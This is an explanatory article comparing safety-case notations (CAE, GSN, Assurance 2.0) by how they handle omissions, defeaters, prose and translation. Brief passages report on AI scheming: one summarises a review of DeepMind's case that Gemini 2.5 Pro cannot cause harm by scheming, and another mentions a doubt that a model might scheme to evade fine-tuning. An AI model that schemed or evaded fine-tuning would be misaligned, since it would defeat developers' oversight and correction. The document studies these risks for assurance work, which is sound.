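| Version | What the company can draw | What shows the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Basic CAE | The claim linked to three subclaims, with or without the argument "consider each hazard" | Nothing |
| CAE blocks | A decomposition block with three subclaims and a side-claim that the list is complete | A side-claim with no evidence, or a block with no side-claim |
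| Core GSN | The goal, the strategy "Argument over identified hazards" and three supporting goals | Nothing, unless the author adds a goal about the list and marks it undeveloped |
| GSN with Assurance Claim Points | The same, with a black square on the link to the strategy | A square that leads to no confidence argument, if the author has drawn the square |

The CAE blocks make an omission easiest to notice, because a side-claim is a normal part of the step and a reviewer who knows the blocks will expect one. This advantage disappears if the author leaves out side-claims to save space, as Bloomfield and colleagues say they often do in outlines.

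In core GSN, an author could add an assumption that the engineers have found all credible hazards. A reviewer could then challenge it, but because an assumption needs no support, the diagram would still look finished.

An example in the GSN standard has this gap. In the fuller version of the press argument, one strategy covers "all identified operating hazards" and a context node refers to the list of them, but no goal or assumption states that the list is complete. The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes the example as partially developed and says that authors should record any significant assumptions. A student who copied the example would still leave out the statement that the hazard list is complete, which is the most important one for the pump.

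Assurance Claim Points help only if somebody writes the arguments they point to. Under the standard's rules, each point, drawn as a square, should have a confidence argument, which may be in another module or in accompanying text. The standard's insulin pump example has nine squares, including two on its list of credible hazards and one on the strategy of arguing over them, but it works out arguments only for the two on the design documentation. These arguments consider, for example, whether a fault in a commercial word processor could have damaged the document. For the rest, the standard refers readers to a separate guidance document. A reviewer who sees a square therefore has to check that there is an argument behind it.

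An author can also fill the gap with a bad argument. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, gives an example: all credible hazards have been identified because no evidence exists of any others. The paper calls this arguing from ignorance, because the argument does not mention any effort to find such evidence. It would be acceptable if it cited a sufficiently thorough search. If the pump's maker put "Nobody has reported any other hazards" beneath the side-claim, the gap would be filled but the battery would still be dangerous.

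The review method in the GSN guidance includes a coverage check, in which the reviewer asks how much of the conclusion the evidence covers. Its example is a conclusion about all hazards with evidence for only some of the known ones. The pump would pass this check, because the company has evidence for every hazard it knows about. The Safety-Critical Systems Club acknowledges that a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to notice that something is missing. For the pump, a reviewer who had worked with batteries would be more useful than either notation.

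### What authors leave out in practice

Greenwell and colleagues also made the most detailed count of mistakes in real safety cases. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could analyse. Two of the researchers read each one separately, noted any reasoning that seemed faulty, and then met to agree on a list.

Two of the cases were preliminary studies for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. One was about reducing the minimum vertical distance between aircraft, and the other about managing the airspace of all its member states as a whole. The remaining case was an argument that a clay formation in Switzerland could hold radioactive waste safely for at least ten million years.

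| Safety case | What the reviewers read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 pages of bulleted text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The agreed total of 45 fallacies counts a fallacy once if both reviewers found it, and leaves out one that they later decided was sound reasoning. Both reviewers therefore found only eight of the 45. Their findings differed partly because Reviewer A stopped marking a mistake that kept recurring. That mistake accounts for 15 of the 29 fallacies in the vertical distance case, so counting it once reduces that case's total to 15. The reviewers also disagreed about which passages in that case were ambiguous, as each found two but they had none in common.

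Five of the 45 fallacies were omissions of key evidence. Another two were fallacious composition, which Greenwell and colleagues later classified as a kind of omission. Both fallacious compositions were in the whole airspace case, which contained two alternative arguments, one based on showing that each geographic area is safe. Neither argument covered how areas affect each other, for example when a controller hands an aircraft to a controller in the next area. A CAE decomposition block would have called for a side-claim about this. GSN did not require one, though the case could have included it as a goal.

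A different kind of gap was more common in the vertical distance case. One claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crews' training design was valid. Three of its four premises were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, but a programme can be fully specified and still teach the wrong things. Adding a strategy such as "Argument over parts of the training" would not have helped. An author who had to write a side-claim would have needed something like "Training is valid if somebody has specified it", and might have noticed the problem.

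The table doesn't show that GSN produces more fallacies than ordinary text. The cases covered different subjects and were at different stages, and the reviewers read only the GSN parts of the two airspace cases. Both reviewers found the radioactive waste case the most convincing, which may be because its authors simply argued better. None of the three cases used CAE.

Later studies do not settle the matter either. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) reviews published methods for arguing that a system is secure. Of 16 methods for creating a complete case, five came with no example of evidence. Some methods did not state their strategy explicitly, so the reviewers tried to infer it from the example cases. However, the review covers researchers' proposals, which may be less complete than the cases companies submit to regulators.

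*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts recorded doubts about safety arguments into seven broad categories. It draws on six safety arguments from ten papers, found by searching the literature from 2004 to 2024, and includes the research team's own arguments about small drones. The search turned up many partial cases that mentioned no doubts, and the study kept only papers that did mention them. That was sensible for listing the kinds of doubt people raise, but nobody can use the results to estimate how often safety cases have gaps.

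The best recent evidence about CAE is a review of a single case. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found when they checked it against CAE. Several of their criticisms are about omissions:

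- The case does not precisely define "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness".
- Its argument steps have no side-warrants, for example to show that the subclaims are complete and do not interact.
- It attaches evidence directly to claims. One claim is that the test tasks reflect the stealth a model would need for real scheming, and no argument explains why the evidence shows this.
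- Its top claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y" and does not mention scheming, although the text limits the argument to harm from scheming.

The reviewers were using Assurance 2.0 and its guidance, although they call these failures to comply with CAE. Basic CAE permits evidence attached directly to a claim and does not require side-warrants. The undefined terms and the overly broad top claim would be faults in any notation. GSN's pattern rules would have caught the "model X" wording if it had been marked as a blank to fill in.

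No study appears to have compared how often authors leave things out in CAE and in GSN. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers, but to test whether their list of fallacies helps reviewers. A fair comparison of the notations could give several teams the pump with its three listed hazards, assign each team a notation, and count how many of the finished cases include anything about whether the hazard list is complete.

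## How each notation records doubts and counter-evidence

A diagram that contains only support has no place for a reason to disbelieve a claim. The people who draw these diagrams usually want to show that the system is safe rather than find out whether it is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al.) describes building a safety case as motivated reasoning. One result is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that fits what one already believes. For example, developers who expect an AI model to be bad at cyberattacks might test it on tasks that are unlikely to bring out the skill.

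Barrett and colleagues recommend something like a trial, in which the developers argue for safety as strongly as they can and other people look for flaws. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Engineers can debate a doubt about a safety argument without recording the debate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that they often deal with doubts only implicitly, so the next person with the same doubt has to start again. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, criticised bias in safety cases, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) links GSN's challenge notation to his criticisms.

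### Challenges in GSN

The dialectic extension in version 3 of GSN adds a link and a mark. The link, called Challenges, is a dashed line with an open arrowhead. It starts from a goal or a solution and can point to any element or any other link. The mark is a cross, which the author draws over an element or link that a challenge has defeated.

If a customer returns a kettle whose switch opened at 145 °C, the kettle maker can add the inspection report as a solution, draw a Challenges link from it to the goal that the switch opens at 130 °C, and put a cross on that goal. A challenge that comes from a goal instead of a solution is incomplete until that goal has its own argument and evidence. An author can also challenge a challenge, for instance with evidence that the customer tampered with the switch.

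The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns authors to attach a challenge to the right part of the argument. If the factory has changed its switch supplier since the laboratory test, the challenge belongs on the link between the test report and the goal. The report is still accurate about the 200 kettles tested, but it no longer supports a claim about the kettles now on sale.

Choosing the target of a challenge is harder when a goal has two supporting goals. In the kettle argument, the objection about leftover heat is that the two subclaims, even if true, are not enough. GSN's rules treat the links to the two supporting goals as one indivisible inference, but a Challenges link cannot point to both. The author must insert a strategy between the goal and its supporting goals, then challenge the strategy and put the cross there. Deleting a strategy normally leaves the argument unchanged, but deleting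 this one would also delete the objection.

GSN's confidence extension has no such restriction, so an author can draw one Assurance Claim Point across all the links without adding a strategy. Defending the step therefore takes less redrawing than attacking it. The extra redrawing is a small inconvenience for an author, but it could be more awkward for a reviewer who isn't allowed to edit the argument.

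The cross does not spread automatically through the argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club leaves experts to judge how it affects the other elements, and expects authors to revise the argument more often than they mark defeat all the way up. In one of its examples, a higher goal is supported by three others, which might concern the product, the development process and experience in the field. A challenge defeats one of them, and the experts decide that the higher goal still stands, with weaker support.

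To interpret an unanswered challenge, a reader also has to know which process the team chose. In the guidance's worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, and defeating the challenge reinstates the target. The guidance also allows a process in which a challenge only raises a doubt to consider later.

### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets stricter rules for recording doubts. A defeater is a red node containing a claim that something is wrong, which can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". People investigate it by building an argument beneath it that confirms or refutes the claim.

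In Assurance 2.0, a defeater can point to any node but not to a link. Links only show which nodes belong together, and every step has an argument node that represents the reasoning. A reviewer who is worried about leftover heat can point a defeater at the argument node, or at the side-claim, without first changing the argument.

Every claim is true, false or unsupported, and these are the main rules for working out which:

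| Situation | Status of the claim |
|---|---|
| All its subclaims and any side-claim are true | True |
| At least one of them is false or unsupported | Unsupported |
| It has nothing beneath it, and the author has not marked it as an assumption | Unsupported |
| It interprets evidence, and the evidence strongly contradicts it | False |
| A defeater against it, or against its argument node, is true or still uninvestigated | Unsupported |
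| The only defeater against it is false | The same as if there were no defeater |
| An exact defeater, which states its direct opposite, is true | False |
| An exact defeater is false | True |

A false subclaim leaves the claim above it unsupported, but does not make it false. If some switches open at 135 °C, the subclaim about 130 °C is false, but the plate may still stay below the 160 °C at which the base softens. Concluding from this that the kettle overheats would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

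An unsupported claim leaves every claim above it unsupported, so one uninvestigated doubt near the bottom is enough to leave the safety case incomplete.

The method treats the reasoning in each argument node as sound unless a defeater points to it. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a tick box because a defeater can record what is wrong. The disadvantage is that a node nobody has reviewed looks the same as one that several reviewers have accepted.

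### A light bulb

In one example, an electrician has just installed a light. The top claim is that the light is OK. Its subclaims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and the side-claim is that there is nothing else to consider. All of these have support, so the top claim is true.

A reviewer then points a defeater at the side-claim, on the grounds that a light that works today may soon fail. Beneath the defeater are three ways this could happen: the bulb, the switch or the wiring could fail in the near future. Any one of them would confirm the defeater. The electrician answers the point about the bulb with an exact defeater, "Bulb has long life", and evidence that the bulb is an LED. The rules then give these results:

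1. "Bulb has long life" is true, so the claim that the bulb will soon wear out is false.
2. Nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the claims that they will soon fail are unsupported.
3. None of the three reasons is true, so the reviewer's defeater is unsupported.
4. An unsupported defeater still counts against its target, so the side-claim is unsupported, and so is the top claim.

The electrician has given a good answer about the bulb, but it is reasonable that the case is still open, because "OK" had only meant "OK now". Bloomfield and colleagues would revise the claim to state how long the light should last, add an argument about its future performance, and mark the defeater as addressed.

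If the electrician also shows that the switch and the wiring will last, all three reasons for the reviewer's defeater are false. The defeater is still only unsupported, and it keeps blocking the top claim, because a step in which any one reason is enough can only make its claim true or unsupported. The rule works this way because refuting three reasons does not rule out a fourth. An electrician who is sure that the list is complete has to point an exact defeater at the reviewer's defeater and argue directly that the light will last.

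### Rules and judgement

Neither core GSN nor basic CAE has a way to mark counter-evidence. In basic CAE, an author can write a doubt in an "other" node, but the doubt has no effect on the claims. The table therefore compares an optional GSN extension with a method built on CAE.

| | GSN's dialectic extension | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what a successful challenge does to the rest? | Experts, case by case | Fixed rules |
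| Do refuted doubts stay on record? | If the author chooses | If the author chooses |
| What do tools check? | The standard requires no checks | Whether the argument is complete and which claims a doubt affects |

The first row matters most. In the example, if one of the three supporting goals fails, GSN experts could still accept the higher goal. The guidance suggests recording their reasons in the accompanying text, which may be the only place they appear. In Assurance 2.0, the higher claim would become unsupported, and the author would have to build and justify a new step from the two remaining subclaims. That takes more work, but a reviewer can see the new step and question it.

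In Assurance 2.0, people still judge whether a defeater affects the node it points to and whether the argument beneath the defeater is good. They can also accept a defeater as a residual risk. The rules then treat the defeater as false, and the claims above it can become true again. A careless author could use this to close a case, but the author has to mark and justify each accepted risk, which at least shows reviewers where to look.

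GSN's symbols have no "unsupported" status, but its guidance does use the idea, although Bloomfield and colleagues describe GSN as having only true and defeated. In one example, a challenge defeats a strategy, but the experts still consider the goal above it true. The guidance describes that goal as unsupported and in need of repair. The goal carries no cross, so a reader could easily take it for a sound one.

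The two methods differ less in how they keep refuted doubts. A GSN author can leave them in the finished diagram, or move them to an earlier version, a separate module or a hidden layer. An Assurance 2.0 author can keep them as commentary, which the software can hide. Some people prefer to leave refuted doubts out. Bloomfield and colleagues quote their colleague Shankar's remark that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Others want to see that the developers have already considered the objections they would raise themselves.

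Clarissa, the software for Assurance 2.0, builds on Adelard's ASCE, according to SRI. It treats any true defeater as defeating whatever it points to. In May 2024 it could not yet evaluate a claim as false, so it did not yet fully support the rules involving "false". The commercial version of ASCE lets authors draw GSN challenges. Astah, another GSN tool, supports a more complex kind of defeasible reasoning, so the effect of a challenge may depend on the tool.

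### Eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation builds a safety argument from doubts. To show that a kettle is safe, the author lists the ways it could be unsafe and eliminates them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, proposed the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute as a basis for deciding how much confidence an assurance case deserves. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who suggested in 1620 that people could establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false.

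*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three types of defeater in this approach. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim might be false, an undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust evidence, and an undercutting defeater points to a flaw in the rule that connects premises to a conclusion. GSN's guidance instead uses "rebut" for a challenge made with a goal and "undercut" for one made with a solution, whatever is being challenged. "Undercutting defeater" may therefore mean either a gap in the reasoning or a piece of counter-evidence.

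An Assurance 2.0 author can argue this way by attaching an exact defeater, such as "The kettle is unsafe", to the top claim and then refuting it. Bloomfield and colleagues generally prefer a positive argument but accept that a negative one can counteract complacency. They also cite reports that eliminative argumentation has succeeded on real systems, including the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

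Somebody also has to show that the list of doubts is complete, as with the list of hazards in an argument over hazards. Phrasing the doubts negatively may help, since someone listing ways a kettle could be unsafe is more likely to think of a new one.

It is also unclear how much confidence an eliminated doubt should add. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt" and holds that it increases as doubts are eliminated. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a doubt raises confidence or only restores it to its level before anyone thought of the doubt. If it does raise confidence, an author could make a case look stronger by inventing weak objections and refuting them.

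### Defeaters in use

Recent research suggests that people record defeaters poorly in any notation. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that people document defeaters in an ad hoc way. Several of the defeaters they found amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". They propose a one-page card for each defeater, based on 16 criteria. The card records who raised the defeater, what it assumes, how serious it is, what people have done about it and what risk remains.

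One of the cards by Gohar and colleagues concerns a drone that has to detect nearby aircraft and other hazards. The safety argument assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors, and that this happened in 15 of 100 test missions. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that an author could put such details in the diagram with GSN Version 3, but cite earlier work showing that this soon makes a diagram unwieldy. They have applied the cards in detail to only two systems and have not tested whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

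A card also does not ensure that anyone looks for the important doubts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* warns that the search for defeaters depends on the judgement and creativity of analysts, who can have the same confirmation bias that the search is meant to correct. Gohar and colleagues also describe "defeater hacking", in which an author deliberately records minor doubts and omits serious ones. GSN's cross and the rules of Assurance 2.0 cannot detect such omissions, because they apply only to doubts that somebody has written down.

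Some researchers use language models to help find or assess doubts. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes practical experience of using them to generate defeaters. Barrett and colleagues used one to estimate how likely eight published doubts about an AI cybersecurity case were to hold up. They asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and combined the answers. The combined estimate was 19 per cent for the doubt that the model covered by the case might scheme to evade fine-tuning, and between 62 and 73 per cent for each of the other seven. The estimates varied by several points when the researchers repeated the procedure, so they give little guidance on which of the seven to investigate first.

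## Diagrams, prose and what readers understand

Authors can use either notation to draw a safety argument as a diagram or write it in ordinary sentences. The notations differ more in how much text authors are expected to put in the boxes or attach to them. People often think of GSN as something engineers draw and CAE as something they write, and the University of York did develop GSN when most safety cases were text. *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, York's account of the effects of its own research, describes industry as relying "almost exclusively" on narrative until then. In *Safety Case Development*, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, also from York, were looking for a way to manage safety cases that kept getting larger, more complex and more expensive.

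### CAE in documents and in diagrams

The words "claim", "argument" and "evidence" work as well for headings as for labels on boxes. A long safety report may open each chapter with a numbered claim, use the arguments for it as headings, and end with a table listing the document behind each piece of evidence. Companies seeking approval for a reactor design in Britain often organise their reports this way because they have too many supporting documents to show in one diagram.

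For the kettle, one row of the table would have "The switch opens when the plate reaches 130 °C" under claims, "Test of 200 kettles" under arguments, and the laboratory's report number under evidence. In the next row, about the current, the evidence cell would stay empty until somebody found the wiring diagram.

A table like this works well as an index but is less good at showing how the claims fit together. The numbering can show that claims 1.1 and 1.2 support claim 1, but if claim 1.2 also supports claim 4, the writer has to add a cross-reference or repeat the row. The side-claim about leftover heat can have its own row, but the three column headings don't prompt the writer to add one.

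People who draw CAE diagrams also write a good deal of prose. Adelard explains that an evidence node usually summarises a report and links to it. In Assurance 2.0, the reasoning is in the prose of the argument nodes, so someone who receives only a printout with short labels sees the claims but not the reasons connecting them.

### Text in GSN

The Safety-Critical Systems Club defines each GSN element as a symbol with a written statement. Its standard has no text-only form, so prose alone is not GSN, even if it contains every goal in the right order. The closest equivalent in text is structured prose, in which the author writes ordinary sentences but labels each statement as a claim, context, a strategy or evidence.

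The Club's guidance recommends short text in most elements and warns against the "essay in the box", a long summary of the argument inside a single goal, strategy or solution. For example, the kettle maker might write the goal "The cut-out, which passed a test on 200 kettles, opens at 130 °C and stops all current to the plate". This contains two claims and a summary of some evidence, so a reviewer cannot tell which claim the test report beneath it supports. The guidance suggests checking whether a goal has more than one verb phrase, which is a sign of this problem. The kettle maker should write one goal about the temperature and another about the current, and put the test in a solution.

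A GSN solution does not need to summarise the report it refers to, whereas Adelard's practice in CAE is to include a summary. A CAE reviewer can therefore learn what a report found without opening it, but has to trust the author's summary. A GSN reviewer has to open the report or rely on the goal above it. Under GSN's guidance, authors should still write strategies, justifications, assumptions and definitions in as much detail as readers need.

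The Club describes it as common practice to provide a narrative with the diagram, which can hold text that does not fit in the boxes. The UK Ministry of Defence advises instead that diagrams should need little supporting documentation beyond the references in context boxes, the assumptions and the justifications. It gives the same advice for GSN and claim trees, so it evidently does not regard either as the textual notation.

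The Club also explains how to turn a written safety case into GSN. The author highlights the claims, assumptions and evidence in the text, works out how they are linked, and draws the result. This is meant to help reviewers, who too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument in a document and then spend several rounds of comments on its presentation. The Club expects an argument in GSN to take "minimal effort" to understand. But the checks it lists for this stage mostly test whether the author followed the rules, for example whether each strategy describes an approach instead of making a claim, and a reviewer could do them without understanding the argument.

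### Safety arguments without diagrams

Some people find diagrams of arguments confusing. In *Safety Case Notations*, Holloway admits to being one of them and rewrites a small GSN argument about a control system in five kinds of text: ordinary prose, structured prose, an indented outline, a table like a school geometry proof, and nested brackets like those in the programming language LISP.

In structured prose, the kettle argument might read as follows, with the labels in italics:

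> This argument establishes the *claim* that the kettle does not overheat when someone switches it on empty, in the *context* that "overheat" means the heating plate reaches 160 °C. We establish three *sub-claims*: (1) the switch opens when the plate reaches 130 °C, (2) no current reaches the plate once the switch is open, and (3) the plate gains no more than 20 °C after the current stops. The *evidence* for sub-claim 1 is a test of 200 kettles. The *evidence* for sub-claim 3 is a temperature log from the same test.

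The proof form begins with the conclusion to be proved, that the kettle does not overheat, and what is given: (A) "overheat" means the plate reaches 160 °C. A table follows.

| Statement | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. The switch opens when the plate reaches 130 °C | Test of 200 kettles |
| 2. No current reaches the plate once the switch is open | |
| 3. The plate gains no more than 20 °C after the current stops | Temperature log from the same test |
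| 4. The plate gets no hotter than 150 °C | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5. The kettle does not overheat | Given (A), 4 |

Neither version has any evidence for the claim about the current. The table has an empty cell beside that claim, but nothing in the prose marks the gap, so a reader could easily miss it. The table also includes the step to 150 °C, which the prose skips. Because every line in a proof needs a reason, the writer is more likely to notice when a line is missing.

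Holloway's examples differ in similar ways. Part of the control system argument is that the software's integrity level, a grade of how rigorously it was developed, is appropriate to the hazards. The outline states that the primary protection system reached level 4, but not that its hazards require level 4. The proof states this requirement on a separate line, with the hazard list and the guidelines on levels as the reason. The Safety-Critical Systems Club uses almost the same point as an example of a question that a GSN diagram could prompt, and here the proof, a table without boxes, shows where to look for the answer.

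Prose also repeats claims, and each repetition is a chance to make a mistake. One claim in the ordinary prose version is that "all identified hazards have been identified or sufficiently mitigated". The second "identified" should be "eliminated". As written, the claim is true of any identified hazard, even if nothing has been done about it. The outline states this claim only once, and correctly.

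The bracketed version is hard to read, but it shows exactly where each piece of context applies, because the brackets enclose everything the context covers. The hazard list appears once and covers both the argument about hazards and the argument about software, whereas in the outline Holloway has to mention it under both.

Holloway predicts that engineers will eventually use text as the main way to write and analyse safety cases, with diagrams in a supporting role. He cites law and philosophy, where researchers have studied diagrams of arguments but nearly everybody still writes prose. The comparison is not very close, because engineers, unlike courts, have to update their arguments when a supplier changes a part, and links between boxes help them trace what the change affects. He also mentions that the clearest safety case in his earlier work was in prose. This is probably the radioactive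 waste case from the study of fallacies, which may have been clearer because its writers argued better.

*Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (Heavner and Holloway, 2017) develops two fuller forms. In the monograph form, the author states the main conclusion, lists the premises from the top down, argues for them from the bottom up, and ends with a glossary. The tabular form is the same except that it puts the argument in a table with columns for a label, a conclusion and its support.

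They based some of these choices on psychological studies of how people learn from texts. According to these studies, readers who know little about a subject do better with a fully explicit text, while readers who know more learn better when they have to fill gaps themselves. Heavner and Holloway therefore suggest the monograph for newcomers and the table, which can leave some steps unstated, for experts. The advice about experts is doubtful for a safety case, because the studies were about learning, and a reviewer who fills a gap in a safety case may supply a reason that its author never had.

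They also advise authors to state each assumption only once, because repetition can make readers more confident than the argument deserves. This is difficult even in their own example. Its opening section assumes the makers have found all *software* hazards, but a row of the table assumes they have found all hazards. Only the broader assumption covers a hazard such as a sticking valve.

### The Nimrod Review and the look of safety cases

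*The Nimrod Review*, the report of Haddon-Cave's inquiry, contains twelve criticisms of military safety cases, which Haddon-Cave repeated to a nuclear industry audience in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Several concern form. Safety cases were too long and repetitive, often because their writers wanted the length to justify the price. The language was obscure, the format was mechanical, and minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones.

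GSN appears once in this list, in a complaint that outside consultants who might never have seen the type of aircraft were charging large sums for heaps of paperwork, including "outsized Goal Structured Notation charts". The complaint is as much about the consultants' lack of practical knowledge as about the charts, and it also covers their written documents. Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases, which he wanted to rename "risk cases", should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. None of these principles favours a particular notation.

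He also warned in the speech that GSN charts can become too complex, and said he had seen some that were yards long. He added that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the author starts from the goal of proving that the system is "fault free". GSN authors usually claim only that a system is "acceptably safe", but the worry is still reasonable, and it applies equally to CAE, whose authors can also start by writing the conclusion they want.

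Haddon-Cave also passed on a list of traps from Tim Kelly of York. One is the "illusion of pictures", in which complex, coloured diagrams full of links dazzle people and make them overconfident. Kelly names CAE as well as GSN, and says nobody can judge an argument by counting its boxes. In another trap, the author of a GSN diagram claims that the makers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and refers the reader to the hazard log, although the real situation is less tidy. The same claim would be just as misleading in a CAE table.

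Most of what went wrong with the Nimrod's safety case had little to do with notation. The aircraft's manufacturers took four years to produce it. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and few of them knew it existed. About 40 per cent of the risks were still open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, but the case was signed off anyway, during a PowerPoint session. An empty cell or a hollow diamond can show that a risk is still open, but this only helps if someone looks at it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* likewise predicts that better working methods will improve safety cases more than new notations or tools.

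Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He did not think a safety case needed to include the detailed assessment of every risk, as long as it identified the methods used and where to find the details. A CAE table and a GSN solution can both give this information.

### Reading the symbols

A chart that is yards wide is hard to read partly because of its size. If a chart three yards (2.7 metres) wide with 10-point text is reduced to fit across an A3 sheet (42 centimetres), the text shrinks to about 1.5 points. The reader can then make out little except the shapes and arrows.

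Some GSN shapes are easier to tell apart than others when a diagram is shrunk. Readers can still tell solutions, which are circles, from goals, which are rectangles. But assumptions and justifications are both ovals, distinguished only by a small A or J. At that size, readers can't tell an assumption, which nobody has supported, from a justification, which gives the reason for a choice.

GSN used to have separate symbols for a criterion, a constraint, a stakeholder, a problem and a model. The Safety-Critical Systems Club now discourages them because a suitably worded context box can replace each one with little loss of meaning. The problem symbol had the same shape as a goal and differed only in colour or shading. On a poor photocopy, the hollow arrowhead on its link might have been the only sign that it was an objection and not a supporting claim. Removing these symbols left readers with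 fewer shapes to learn, but it also put more kinds of information into the context box, whose meaning was already unclear.

GSN draws claims in the same shape that CAE uses for evidence, which creates another difficulty for engineers who move between the notations. Someone used to GSN could glance at the bottom row of a CAE diagram and mistake the evidence for claims that still need support.

### Testing notations on readers

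Supporters of GSN say diagrams make safety arguments easier to build, manage and explain. Holloway thinks this is almost certainly true for people who prefer pictures, and suspects that people who prefer words may struggle with them. His evidence is mainly his own experience, and a preference for one format does not show that a person understands it better. Writing in 2008, he believed nobody had properly tested the alternatives, probably because a fair experiment would be difficult to design.

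The experimenters would have to decide whether it matters most that an argument is easy to write, read, check or update. They would need to know who the readers are and whether those readers prefer words or pictures. They would also have to decide whether it is worse for a good argument to leave people unconvinced or for a bad argument to convince them.

That last choice can change the result. Suppose reviewers see ten sound arguments and ten flawed ones in each of two notations. They accept nine sound and seven flawed arguments in notation A, and seven sound and three flawed in notation B. Notation A is more persuasive, with 16 acceptances against 10. But reviewers judge 14 of the 20 arguments correctly in notation B and only 12 in notation A, and they accept fewer than half as many flawed arguments in B. An experiment that measured only which notation people found clearer might easily favour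 A.

York has since tested GSN on users, though against a new notation instead of text. In *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*, Selviandro (2021) designed symbols for SACM, the Object Management Group's metamodel, which had none of its own in version 2.0. Selviandro drew symbols for the elements in order of priority, taking account of existing notations and known principles of visual design, and recorded the reasons for each choice. Related elements are meant to look related, so that a reader who knows the symbol for a claim can recognise its variants.

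Selviandro then had two groups of participants build assurance cases using the new symbols and GSN. The experiment measured how accurately they used each notation and how long they took to produce a correct case. It also covered how intuitive they found the symbols, whether they could identify the variants of an element, and what they thought of each notation. A further experiment compared the new symbols with an alternative set for SACM. In a survey, experienced users gave their views on how clear and useful the notation was. The main reported result is that experienced users found the new notation more intuitive than an existing one. The Object Management Group adopted the new notation in version 2.1 of SACM.

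This is better evidence than one person's difficulty with diagrams, but it mostly concerns a different question from the one regulators face. The participants built assurance cases, and someone can quickly draw a bad argument with every symbol in the right place. A reader can also find a notation intuitive and still not notice that a claim has no evidence. Selviandro designed the notation used in the experiment, and proposes a further experiment with more experienced users and more complex examples. *A Visual Notation for the Representation of Assurance Cases using SACM 2*, which introduced the symbols and explained how to use them, had also called for empirical tests of their benefits.

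Selviandro's experiments did not include CAE, and nobody appears to have published a direct trial of CAE against GSN. Such a trial would have to separate the effect of the notation from the effect of the format. If readers understood a GSN diagram better than a CAE table, it might be because the diagram was a picture. If they understood a CAE diagram better than a GSN diagram, it might be because the CAE boxes contained more text. Experimenters could give four groups of reviewers the same kettle argument, with the same missing wiring diagram, each in a different form: a GSN diagram, a CAE diagram, a CAE table or structured prose with GSN's labels. They could then count how many reviewers in each group asked what supports the claim about the current, and how many accepted the argument without asking.

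## Translating a case from one notation to the other

If a supplier delivers a GSN safety case to a customer whose reviewers work in CAE, someone has to redraw the case or find a tool that converts it. Much of the translation is easy, because a goal in GSN is a claim in CAE and a solution is an item of evidence. The rest is harder because the two notations let authors leave out different things, so the translator may have to supply something the author never wrote down.

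### SACM as a common model

A case in either notation can be translated into SACM, OMG's metamodel, which defines the kinds of element a model may contain and how they may connect. If six tools each store safety cases in their own format, converting directly between every pair, in both directions, takes 30 converters, while converting to and from one shared format takes 12. OMG therefore requires software that conforms to SACM to import and export cases as XMI, a kind of XML file for exchanging models.

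SACM has claims, references to artefacts such as test reports, and relationships between them. The relationships are elements too. For example, an AssertedInference has one or more sources (the premises), a target (the conclusion) and an optional ArgumentReasoning that explains the step. AssertedEvidence and AssertedContext work similarly for evidence and background. Every claim has a status, such as "asserted", "assumed", "needsSupport" (not yet supported) or "axiomatic" (declared true without argument).

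Two published mappings connect the notations to SACM. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* covers only GSN and was written for SACM 2.1 (2020). It gives its rules in words and in code. OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, the annex drafted for SACM 2.4, covers both GSN and CAE.

The draft annex has no official standing so far. OMG published SACM 2.4 as a beta in September 2026, but the formal version, which tool makers have to follow to comply, is still 2.3. The annex in 2.3 only links to web pages about the mappings. OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF — Open Issues*, a list of proposed changes, still showed the revision of the annex as open in June 2026. The annex is also informative, so a tool could conform to version 2.4 and ignore it.

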